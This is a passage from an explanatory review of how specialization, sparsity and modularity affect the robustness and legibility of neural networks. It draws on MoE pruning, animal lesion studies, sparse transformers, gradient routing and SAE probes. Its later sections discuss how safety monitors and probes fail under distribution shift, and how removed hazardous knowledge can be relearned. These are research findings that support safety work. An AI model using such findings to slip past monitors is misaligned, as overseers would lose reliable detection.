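Shorter training runs, on 130 billion tokens, showed the same pattern, with EMO scoring slightly higher on MMLU and slightly lower on the other four. Training for modularity therefore seems to reduce performance slightly.

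EMO also withstands the removal of experts only when the task does not use them, as theory predicts for a dedicated code. When Wang and colleagues kept random experts instead of relevant ones, accuracy quickly approached chance as the number of experts fell. Small sets of EMO's experts did worse on questions from mixed subjects than small models trained from scratch.

Developers may be able to gain some of this modularity without training a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained a finished standard model on another 50 billion tokens with the pool rule. With 16 experts, it scored 35.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 39.9 percent for EMO. They also suggest that an overseer could look for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that activates experts for creative writing, but they did not test this.

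### Removing experts from ordinary models

Developers also prune experts from standard models to save memory, which shows how such models respond to damage. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removed a quarter of the experts in gpt-oss-20b. The abilities the model lost depended on how they chose the experts to remove:

| How the method ranks experts | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | MMLU |
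|---|---|---|---|
| No experts removed | 76.7% | 64.5% | 84.0% |
| Routing probability and size of output | 73.3% | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| Routing probability alone | 46.7% | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| Extra protection for the worst-affected subject | 63.3% | 65.5% | 79.5% |

The ranking that preserved mathematics did the most harm to science. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to an unusually strong penalty for uneven use, which made the experts look equally important when averaged over all subjects, even though each mattered more for some subjects than for others. Their method, in the last row, repeatedly finds the subject that the planned removals would harm most and ranks the experts used for that subject higher.

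This trade-off did not appear in Mixtral-8x7B, which had a much weaker penalty and lost its abilities more evenly. The two models also differ in training and number of experts, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed random experts from gpt-oss-20b, its score on competition mathematics fell from 76.7 to 33.3 percent, but its perplexity improved from 126 to 41. Perplexity is a common measure of damage, and it is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. A developer who checked only perplexity would have wrongly concluded that removing the experts improved the model.

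Some researchers treat a model's sensitivity to losing experts as a sign that those experts are specialized. In the 2024 DeepSeekMoE paper, DeepSeek's researchers blocked each token's highest-scoring experts and let the router choose from the rest. Their model's performance fell more than a conventional MoE's, and they concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts were less redundant. In *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, Park and Park (2025) similarly disable a newly added expert temporarily during training and keep it only if the model's loss rises without it.

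These tests can't show that specialization causes fragility, because they use fragility to measure specialization. They measure whether an expert is replaceable. As with the sixteen-unit code described earlier, this is separate from whether the expert has one job. The distinction also matters for safety, because a model can lose safe behavior more easily if that behavior depends on a few components with no backup.

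## Recordings and lesions in brains

Animal brains have specialized parts that can still stand in for each other, so they can show how specialization and redundancy coexist. Neuroscientists can record which neurons respond to what, silence a region for a second or two, or examine people and animals after an injury. But they can't retrain a brain with less selective neurons and compare the results, as Leavitt and Morcos did with the units in image classifiers. The evidence from brains is therefore mostly correlations and tests of what a brain loses when a region it has learned to rely on is silenced or damaged.

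### Mixed neurons and mistakes

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and following rules. Many neurons responded to mixtures of task variables. For example, a neuron might fire for one object only when it came second in the sequence. These neurons would have looked disorderly to anyone labeling them one by one, but together they carried information about every aspect of the task.

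Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimensionality of this code by counting how many yes-or-no divisions of the task conditions a linear readout could make. This is the same count that separated pure from mixed units in the example of color and shape. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made mistakes. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a similar pattern in mice, which had to decide which way to turn by applying the XOR rule to two visual cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each neuron carried on average 86 percent less information about the combination of cues on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues.

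Inattention could explain both results, since a distracted animal might make more mistakes and have weaker neural signals of every kind. The mice finished their error trials about as fast as their correct ones, which counts against that explanation. But neither experiment changed the mixing, so neither can show that losing the mixture caused the mistakes.

### Codes that generalize without pure neurons

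Nonlinear mixing lets a readout divide conditions in more ways, but in theory it can also stop the readout from generalizing to new conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) examined whether brains can have both abilities. On each trial, two monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct action earned a drink. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for all four images without warning. After the monkeys had experienced the new rule with one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch. They had evidently learned that the rules came in two sets, or contexts.

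Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, they trained a linear decoder and tested it in two ways. The ordinary test used new trials from the same conditions. The cross-condition test used conditions left out of training. For example, they trained a decoder to identify the context using only rewarded trials, then tested it on unrewarded ones.

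Just before an image appeared, the decoders' average accuracy on the ordinary test across all 35 splits was between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The decoders did worse on a simulated code that had no nonlinear mixing and was adjusted to generalize as well as the real one. A few variables also passed the cross-condition test, including the context and whether the previous trial had earned a reward. In the example of color and shape, this is like lifting one corner of the flat rectangle slightly. A readout can solve XOR if the noise is low enough, and a color readout trained on squares still works on circles.

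Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare, and generalization did not depend mainly on them. The brain represented important variables as consistent directions in neural activity, without dedicating neurons to them, so someone inspecting single neurons would have missed most of the code's structure. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports similar codes in recordings from human patients.

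The arrangement also changed from moment to moment. After the image appeared, decoders could still identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy on conditions included in their training, but they did no better than chance on conditions left out of it. Testing only on the included conditions would not have revealed the change.

When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for the context fell by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the area. Ordinary accuracy fell by an estimated 0.05 to 0.07, with about three times as much uncertainty. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two because the second fall was not significant, but the data don't show that ordinary decoding was unaffected. The monkeys had practiced all eight conditions many times, so only the decoders faced new ones. Bernardi and colleagues assume, but did not test, that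 a code that helps a decoder generalize would also help an animal generalize.

### Pure and mixed neurons side by side

Other recordings contain many more neurons that seem to have a single function. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, trained monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. A colored cue shown afterwards indicated which action would report their answer, so the decision was separate from the movement. Of 691 prefrontal neurons, 117 distinguished "same" from "different", and 68 of those (58 percent) responded to none of the other variables tested. Neurons that encoded the numbers were more often mixed, and only about a third of them responded to a single number variable. The decision signal did not depend on which numbers the monkey had compared, which would help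 the decision generalize to new pairs.

In *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024) found an even wider variety in the superior colliculus, an area that controls eye movements. Two monkeys searched a grid of colored disks for the one that would earn a reward. Of 113 neurons, 25 encoded a single factor, most often whether the monkey had already looked at a disk. Another 13 encoded a disk's likely value, a mixture of factors directly useful for the search, and only 4 encoded arbitrary mixtures. A further 13 changed what they encoded within a fraction of a second. One first indicated whether the monkey had already looked at a disk, then about a tenth of a second later combined this with the disk's color, so no single label would have been right for both moments. The other 58 neurons fitted no category, and Leite and colleagues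 tuned their sorting rules by hand, so the proportions are rough.

Specialization can also exist at one scale and mixing at another. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralyzed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hands and shoulders. Different groups of neurons represented different body parts. Within each group, neurons mixed information about the side of the body and whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement. A map of the groups would have been much easier to read than a list of the neurons.

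Vaccari and colleagues also warn that some neurons may look pure only because nobody has tested them on enough variables. A neuron that responds to "same" in a number task might respond to something unrelated in another task. The 58 percent that Viswanathan and colleagues found is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

### Complex mixtures under noise

A brain could have mixed neurons simply because they are easy to produce. Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, simulated a reservoir, a network of 1,000 units whose random connections to one another never change. Training adjusted only the connections to the output. The network learned a task in which monkeys use trial and error to find which of four targets is rewarded, then keep choosing it. Its units showed nonlinear mixed selectivity without being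 trained to, and their activity resembled recordings from the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex. Mixed neurons in a brain are therefore weak evidence that evolution or learning favored mixing for its benefits.

Enel and colleagues then added increasing amounts of noise, with 30 simulated networks at each level. The more complex forms of mixed selectivity disappeared first. They added the noise to the inputs, which many units share, while Johnston and colleagues' main calculation added it to the neurons after they had encoded the stimulus. This difference matters because the results otherwise seem to conflict, since mixed codes made fewer errors under noise in Johnston and colleagues' calculation. A unit that responds to a combination needs every part of that combination to arrive intact. If noise leaves each of three independent variables readable 80 percent of the time, all three are readable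 at once only 51 percent of the time.

A dedicated unit also made the reservoir more robust. Enel and colleagues trained one extra neuron to indicate whether the network was still searching or had found the target, and fed its output back into the reservoir. This feedback let the network hold the current phase of the task for as long as necessary, whereas its memory of past events otherwise faded. The random units still supplied the mixtures.

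### Silencing one hemisphere

The clearest evidence on redundancy comes from mice that felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right depending on the pole's position. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area at the front of both hemispheres, fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues used light to briefly silence this area in one hemisphere. The pattern soon returned, but not when they silenced both hemispheres, so information from the intact side must have restored it. When they cut the fibers between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the pattern alone.

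Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, followed up this work by recording from both hemispheres while silencing one. Averaged over 79 sessions, the mice chose correctly on 77.3 percent of trials after silencing and 83.9 percent without it, but the effects differed greatly between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept its signal about the coming choice while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the signal in the right, but silencing the right barely affected the left.

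On ordinary trials, Chen and colleagues could predict the lick from either hemisphere, so a recording alone would have suggested that every mouse had a backup. In the asymmetric mice, however, the second copy gave little protection because it depended on the first.

Chen and colleagues defined a hemisphere's modularity as the fraction of its choice signal that it kept while the other hemisphere was silenced. The more modular the intact hemisphere was, the better both the signal and the mouse's performance recovered afterwards. Part of this correlation is expected, because an intact hemisphere that has lost the signal can't restore it. But the signal could have returned from elsewhere in the brain. In strongly asymmetric sessions it did not, which suggests that no other region held a usable copy.

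The mice's experience shaped this organization. They had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send touch signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left one instead. The mice differed in functional modularity even though they all had two strongly connected hemispheres. Even a detailed anatomical map could not have revealed this difference. *Projection-defined modules reveal mouse motor cortex architecture* (Falasconi, Kanodia and colleagues, 2026) provides such a map, dividing the mouse motor cortex into 16 modules according to where its neurons send their output.

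### How modules can stay separate and still help each other

The hemispheres seem to need two incompatible things. Each has to ignore the other when the other is wrong, but has to listen to it when its own signal is gone. Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the connection changes with the state of the receiving hemisphere. They fitted a simple model to trials without any silencing:

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha\,x_t + \beta(z_t)\,x'_t$$

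Here $x_t$ is the strength of the choice signal in one hemisphere at time *t*, $x'_t$ is its strength in the other, and α sets how much of the first hemisphere's signal carries over to the next moment. The other hemisphere's influence, β, can take two values, depending on whether the receiving hemisphere's signal is strong or weak ($z_t$).

Suppose β is 0.05 when the signal is strong and 0.3 when it is weak, and both hemispheres start with a signal of 1. If light wipes out the signal on the right, the left hemisphere loses only 0.05 of its input at the next step. When the light goes off, the right hemisphere has a weak signal, so it takes in 0.3 of the signal on the left at each step and recovers. A fixed β of 0.05 would protect the left just as well but slow the right's recovery, while a fixed β of 0.3 would let the damage spread to the left.

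The real data followed this pattern. In nearly every session, when a hemisphere's own signal was strong, the other hemisphere had less influence on it. Mice with a larger difference between the two states also performed better on ordinary trials, perhaps because the same mechanism limits the spread of the brain's own noise. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by silencing one side late in the wait. The intact side lost less of its signal on trials where that signal had been strong before the silencing. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, so this direct evidence is weaker than the pattern in the undisturbed trials. In Stanford's *Reliable short term memory depends on dynamic safety switches in brain networks*, Li compares the arrangement to modern electricity grids.

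### Injury and recovery

A lasting injury to a specialized part of the brain can cause a narrow loss of ability when that part has no adequate backup. Damage to a small part of the visual system can leave a person unable to recognize familiar faces but still able to recognize most objects. Curtis and Sprague (2021) review a similarly narrow loss in spatial memory in *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*. Patients had to remember where a target had appeared and then look at that place. Damage to the precentral sulcus, a groove toward the back of the frontal lobe, made their eye movements less accurate, mostly for targets on the side of the visual field opposite the injury. The undamaged hemisphere did not make up for the loss. Patients who had tissue removed further forward, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, did not have this problem if the surgery had spared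 the precentral sulcus.

Those patients' brains might have reorganized after the operation, which would hide the original role of the missing tissue. Curtis and his colleagues therefore repeated the test on healthy volunteers, using magnetic pulses to disrupt each area while the volunteers held a location in memory. Again, only disrupting the precentral sulcus impaired memory. In monkeys, however, damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also impairs this kind of memory. If the location of a function can differ between monkeys and people, results from either may not apply to artificial networks.

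Because brains can reorganize, a patient who performs normally months after an injury may have built a new backup instead of having had one all along. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers repeatedly silenced a frontal area that controls eye movements toward the opposite side. On the first day, the mice could hardly make those movements. Over the following days they regained the ability even though the silencing continued, and more neurons in the other hemisphere came to encode the lost direction. Silencing that hemisphere as well took the ability away again. In monkeys, *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* also reports changes in both hemispheres soon after a brain injury.

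How far an injury's effects spread should also depend on the damaged part's connections. Damage to a hub, a region that links many specialized networks, can disrupt many functions if it stops those networks from exchanging information, even though the hub itself may perform no recognizable function. The router in an MoE model has a comparable position, because a fault there can misdirect tokens of every kind, whereas a fault in one expert may affect a few kinds of text.

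### Comparisons with artificial networks

Chen and colleagues built artificial networks partly to vary how a modular system develops, which they could not do with mice. Each network had two modules that represented the two hemispheres, and it learned a version of the whisker task with no silencing during training. To withstand silencing, the networks needed connections between modules that started out weaker than those within them, training that left the connections between modules unchanged, and units that responded nonlinearly. Without these conditions, some networks still learned the task and could hold a choice in memory, but they lacked the modular organization and did not withstand silencing.

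Without being designed to, the robust networks also developed the same state-dependent connection as the mice, in which a module was easier to influence when its signal was weak. When Chen and colleagues gave one module stronger sensory input, it came to drive the other, as in the asymmetric mice. These experiments support a causal role for modular organization, at least in small networks with one simple choice to remember.

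Bernardi and colleagues found that artificial networks can also reproduce the geometry they saw in their recordings. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. From its last hidden layer, a linear decoder could read out nearly all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two splits that the network was trained on passed the cross-condition test. In a simulation of the monkeys' task, many training runs also produced a context signal that generalized, although neither the inputs nor the outputs explicitly included the context. Other runs did not, so the same training method can produce networks that differ in how well their codes generalize.

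The protection in the mice depended on two modules that held the same information and could each maintain it alone. Artificial networks don't necessarily develop such pairs. For example, Csordás and colleagues found two copies of addition in one network, but neither copy could compute the other's sums. Experts in an MoE layer normally process a token separately and have no mechanism for restoring each other's lost information.

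Brains also keep learning after damage, as the mice that regained their eye movements did. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before people use it, so the model can't recruit new neurons when a part fails. Any backup therefore has to exist before the fault. The asymmetric mice show that finding the same information in two places doesn't prove there is a backup.

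## How much easier sparse and modular networks are to understand

Most of the experiments described so far measured robustness and gave only indirect evidence about legibility. Researchers have used several methods to score legibility itself.

One measure of how easy a network is to understand is the size of its circuits, the units and connections that carry out a given behavior. A person can check a circuit of 50 connections by hand, but not one of 50,000. Almost any circuit can be made smaller if worse performance is acceptable, so a fair comparison requires circuits that perform equally well. Another measure is how accurate automated labels remain on new text, as in Herbst and colleagues' tests of experts. The most demanding test is whether an explanation lets people predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, or change its behavior as intended.

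### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and tightened the limit gradually. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survived. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many of them. (A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense, because it uses few experts per token but nearly all of its weights are nonzero.)

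To measure circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one for each neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The training rewarded good performance with few parts switched on. Switching a part off fixed it at its average activity rather than at zero. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which means the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They then counted the connections that remained.

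Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary for their tasks, since performance on a task fell sharply when the researchers disabled its circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

One of these circuits has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its task is to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

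The circuit relies on an attention head, a component that lets a token take information from earlier tokens. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, then copies "values" mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Neurons in the first layer produce two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
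2. A later attention head uses the "any mark" signal as its key and the "which kind" signal as its value. The final token always sends the same positive query, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its kind.
3. A positive copied value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each still took about a day of work. Some of the nodes also had other meanings elsewhere in the training text.

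### Predicting inputs that fool the model

A second circuit makes the model close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. A later head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

An average can rise because there are more brackets or because there is less text. One opening bracket in 10 tokens and two in 20 both give 0.1. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make the model mistakenly close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would make it mistakenly use only one. Both predictions were correct, and the long lists caused the mistake in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit.

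The revised version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) adds that the long-list attack also works on dense models of similar ability. Sparse training therefore did not create this weakness, but made it possible to find by reading the circuit. This is some of the best evidence that sparse networks are easier to understand, because the explanation correctly predicted cases it was not fitted to. The result also gives no sign that sparsity makes networks more brittle, although it concerns one error on one simple task.

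### Small circuits that mislead

A circuit can be small and easy to interpret without showing how the model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on three tasks in English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a phrase with a male name, such as "when Leo ran", and "when" after one with a female name. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

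Pruning can also find a circuit that follows a different rule from the model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near 0. Anyone who used such a circuit to predict the model's behavior on these new inputs would have been wrong.

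Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. The results do not show that sparse training fails, and the bracket circuit passed the kind of test that these circuits failed. But they do mean that the 16-fold difference in size may not make the sparse models 16 times easier to understand.

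Sparse training may also be less necessary than the comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary language models describe the models' activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They use those neurons to trace circuits in models that were not trained to be sparse.

### The cost of sparse training

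Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero parameters constant makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. But Gao and colleagues have struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

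One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to interpret an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP layer, a bridge converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a second map converts it back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the predictions of the dense model alone when one model passes its activity to the other partway through.

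They then tested whether an edit to a readable part of the sparse model would carry over to the dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line starting with "return" as one starting with "while", had a weaker effect. These edits are causal evidence that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but they cover only two simple behaviors in a four-layer model.

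### Labels for individual weights

A circuit explains one behavior, but its parts may do other things on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a single weight has one describable role across the kind of text the model was trained on. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens, such as "the word is *import* or *from*".

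A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and exclude the places where it does not. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss and $L_{\varnothing}$ its loss without the weight. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where rule *f* applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it works only everywhere else. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

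$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only elsewhere brings the loss down to just 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

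| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models did much better, and their relative lead was largest on the strictest test. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which does not match any of these columns.) But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short rule. The percentages also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models does not.

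Part of the gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that measurement noise hides any pattern. A dense weight with a clear function can therefore fail the test because many other weights share that function. The rules are also simple, and most check for a particular token or its neighbor. They describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

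The method can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the code model responded to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights had more specific rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

No published study appears to have compared sparse and dense transformers under distribution shift. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that the code model's loss rose from 2.34 on Python to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. They did not test a dense model on the same text, so we can't tell from these figures whether sparse weights make a model more brittle. They also tested their rules only on text like the training data, so the labels might fail on unfamiliar text.

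### Modular wiring

Another approach is to divide a network into clusters that people can study one at a time. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assigned the units in a layer to clusters and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C, \qquad C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

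With four equal clusters, random weights give a *C* of about 0.25, and completely separate clusters give a *C* of 1.

In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this made circuits smaller. An ordinary network's circuits had 61 percent more parameters on average. Removing the connections between clusters can't explain the difference, because those connections made up less than 0.4 percent of the network.

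But the clusters did not specialize any more than clusters in ordinary networks. Both the modular and the ordinary image classifiers had clusters that were important for particular classes. When a Gemma language model was trained on chemistry questions, neither version had clusters that matched the question categories, and the modular version performed worse. An earlier version of the paper presented this training as an aid to interpretability. The revised version concludes that the modules do not bring the expected benefits, although it still reports smaller circuits. Béna and Goodman also found, in much smaller networks, that structurally separate modules do not necessarily perform separate functions.

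Removing weights after training can make a network more modular without even making its circuits smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned vision transformers, retrained them to recover accuracy, and measured the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. The table also shows how much of their accuracy the networks kept when Zhang replaced the activity of a random 10 percent of nodes with its average:

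| Weights removed | Modularity of the weights | Nodes in an average circuit | Accuracy kept after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% | 76% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 2% |

A dense network with the same extra training kept 74 percent of its accuracy, so pruning caused most of the fragility. The pruned networks were more modular and less robust to damage, but no easier to understand by this measure.

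Zhang suggests that circuits shrink when a network is trained under a sparsity limit from the start, but not when weights are removed from a network whose circuits have already formed. That would explain why Zhang's results differ from those of Gao and colleagues. The two studies also used different kinds of data and tasks, so testing the idea would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

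### Choosing where a network stores knowledge

Developers can also decide in advance which part of a network will learn something, so that nobody has to search for it later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which parts of a network each piece of training data could change. If *a* is the activity of a unit, they replaced it during training with

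$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights. The unit's activity is therefore the same whatever *m* is. If *m* = 1, the data can train the weights that feed the unit, and if *m* = 0, they can't do so through that unit.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reproduce 5 to 9, but it gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The second half therefore contained almost no information about those digits.

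Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that learning to predict the word "California" would affect only one channel of the residual stream in its middle layers. Adding a single number to that channel made the model write about California. The channel also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had assigned only "California" to it. They call this effect absorption. It helps with removing knowledge, because related material can end up in the chosen part of the network even if nobody has labeled it. But it means that "California" is too narrow a label for the channel.

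Shilov and colleagues relied on absorption to confine biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block of a 254-million-parameter model. After they removed these parts, the model had less biology knowledge than models with the same general ability that were trained without biology articles. The method required about 5 percent more computation to reach that level of ability.

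The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology text before it matched a model that had learned the subject normally. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen topics, needed only 13 million. In a separate test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, the remaining parts learned only as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1 percent of that number. This leakage of Spanish into the remaining parts shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are very small.

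Roland and colleagues use labels on the training data to determine which add-on module learns from each text. There is no learned router, so misrouting can't occur, but the developer needs to know in advance which abilities to separate.

Jin and colleagues tested removable experts in three finished models, each with at least 26 billion parameters. To check that the added experts held the hazardous knowledge, they also tried removing the same number of ordinary experts from one model. Its score on hazardous biology questions stayed at about 79 percent, but fell to 64 percent when they removed the added experts instead.

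The measured loss of general ability depends on the baseline. The drop of less than 3 points on MMLU mentioned earlier counts only the removal of the biology experts. Preparing the Qwen model for removal had already lowered its score by 2.3 points, so the total loss was 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models, more than half of the total loss came from questions on biology and health, which make up 15 percent of the test. In Gemma 4, the process for removing cybersecurity knowledge cut the score on school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, although later general training reversed most of that drop.

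Jin and colleagues also gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary training after the removal. The Qwen model's score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, while a version treated with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. However, they put the removable experts back for this training and took them out again afterwards, so those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge the model relearned. The comparison shows that a developer can keep training such a model without restoring most of the knowledge, but not how well the removal would last if an outsider retrained the public version, which lacks those experts.

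## Whether monitors built on specialized features survive distribution shift

A monitor can fail even when the model itself is working normally, as in the earlier example of a probe that stops working when a hospital changes its scanner. An overseer can't detect such a failure from the model's answers, so one who trusts the probe has no reason to investigate.

Specialized features could make probes more reliable. An ordinary linear probe weighs every number in the activations, so it can rely on anything that happened to accompany the property it is meant to detect in its training examples. A probe limited to a few features with single meanings has fewer ways to do this. Most tests of this idea use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on finished models, so they concern features extracted after training, not specialized parts that the model had from the start.

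### Sparse and ordinary probes on shifted text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each SAE probe, they kept the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a logistic regression on them. The ordinary probe was a logistic regression on the raw activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking).

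The probes were tested on eight tasks in which the text differed from the training text. Three tasks changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of tests of grammar and logical inference. On average, the ordinary probes generalized better than those built on specialized features.

The shift may not explain all of that gap. On familiar data, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best in validation for each task. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score, so these probes were already weaker without the shift. They also gave no meaningful average advantage when some of the training labels were wrong, unlike the monosemantic image features described earlier.

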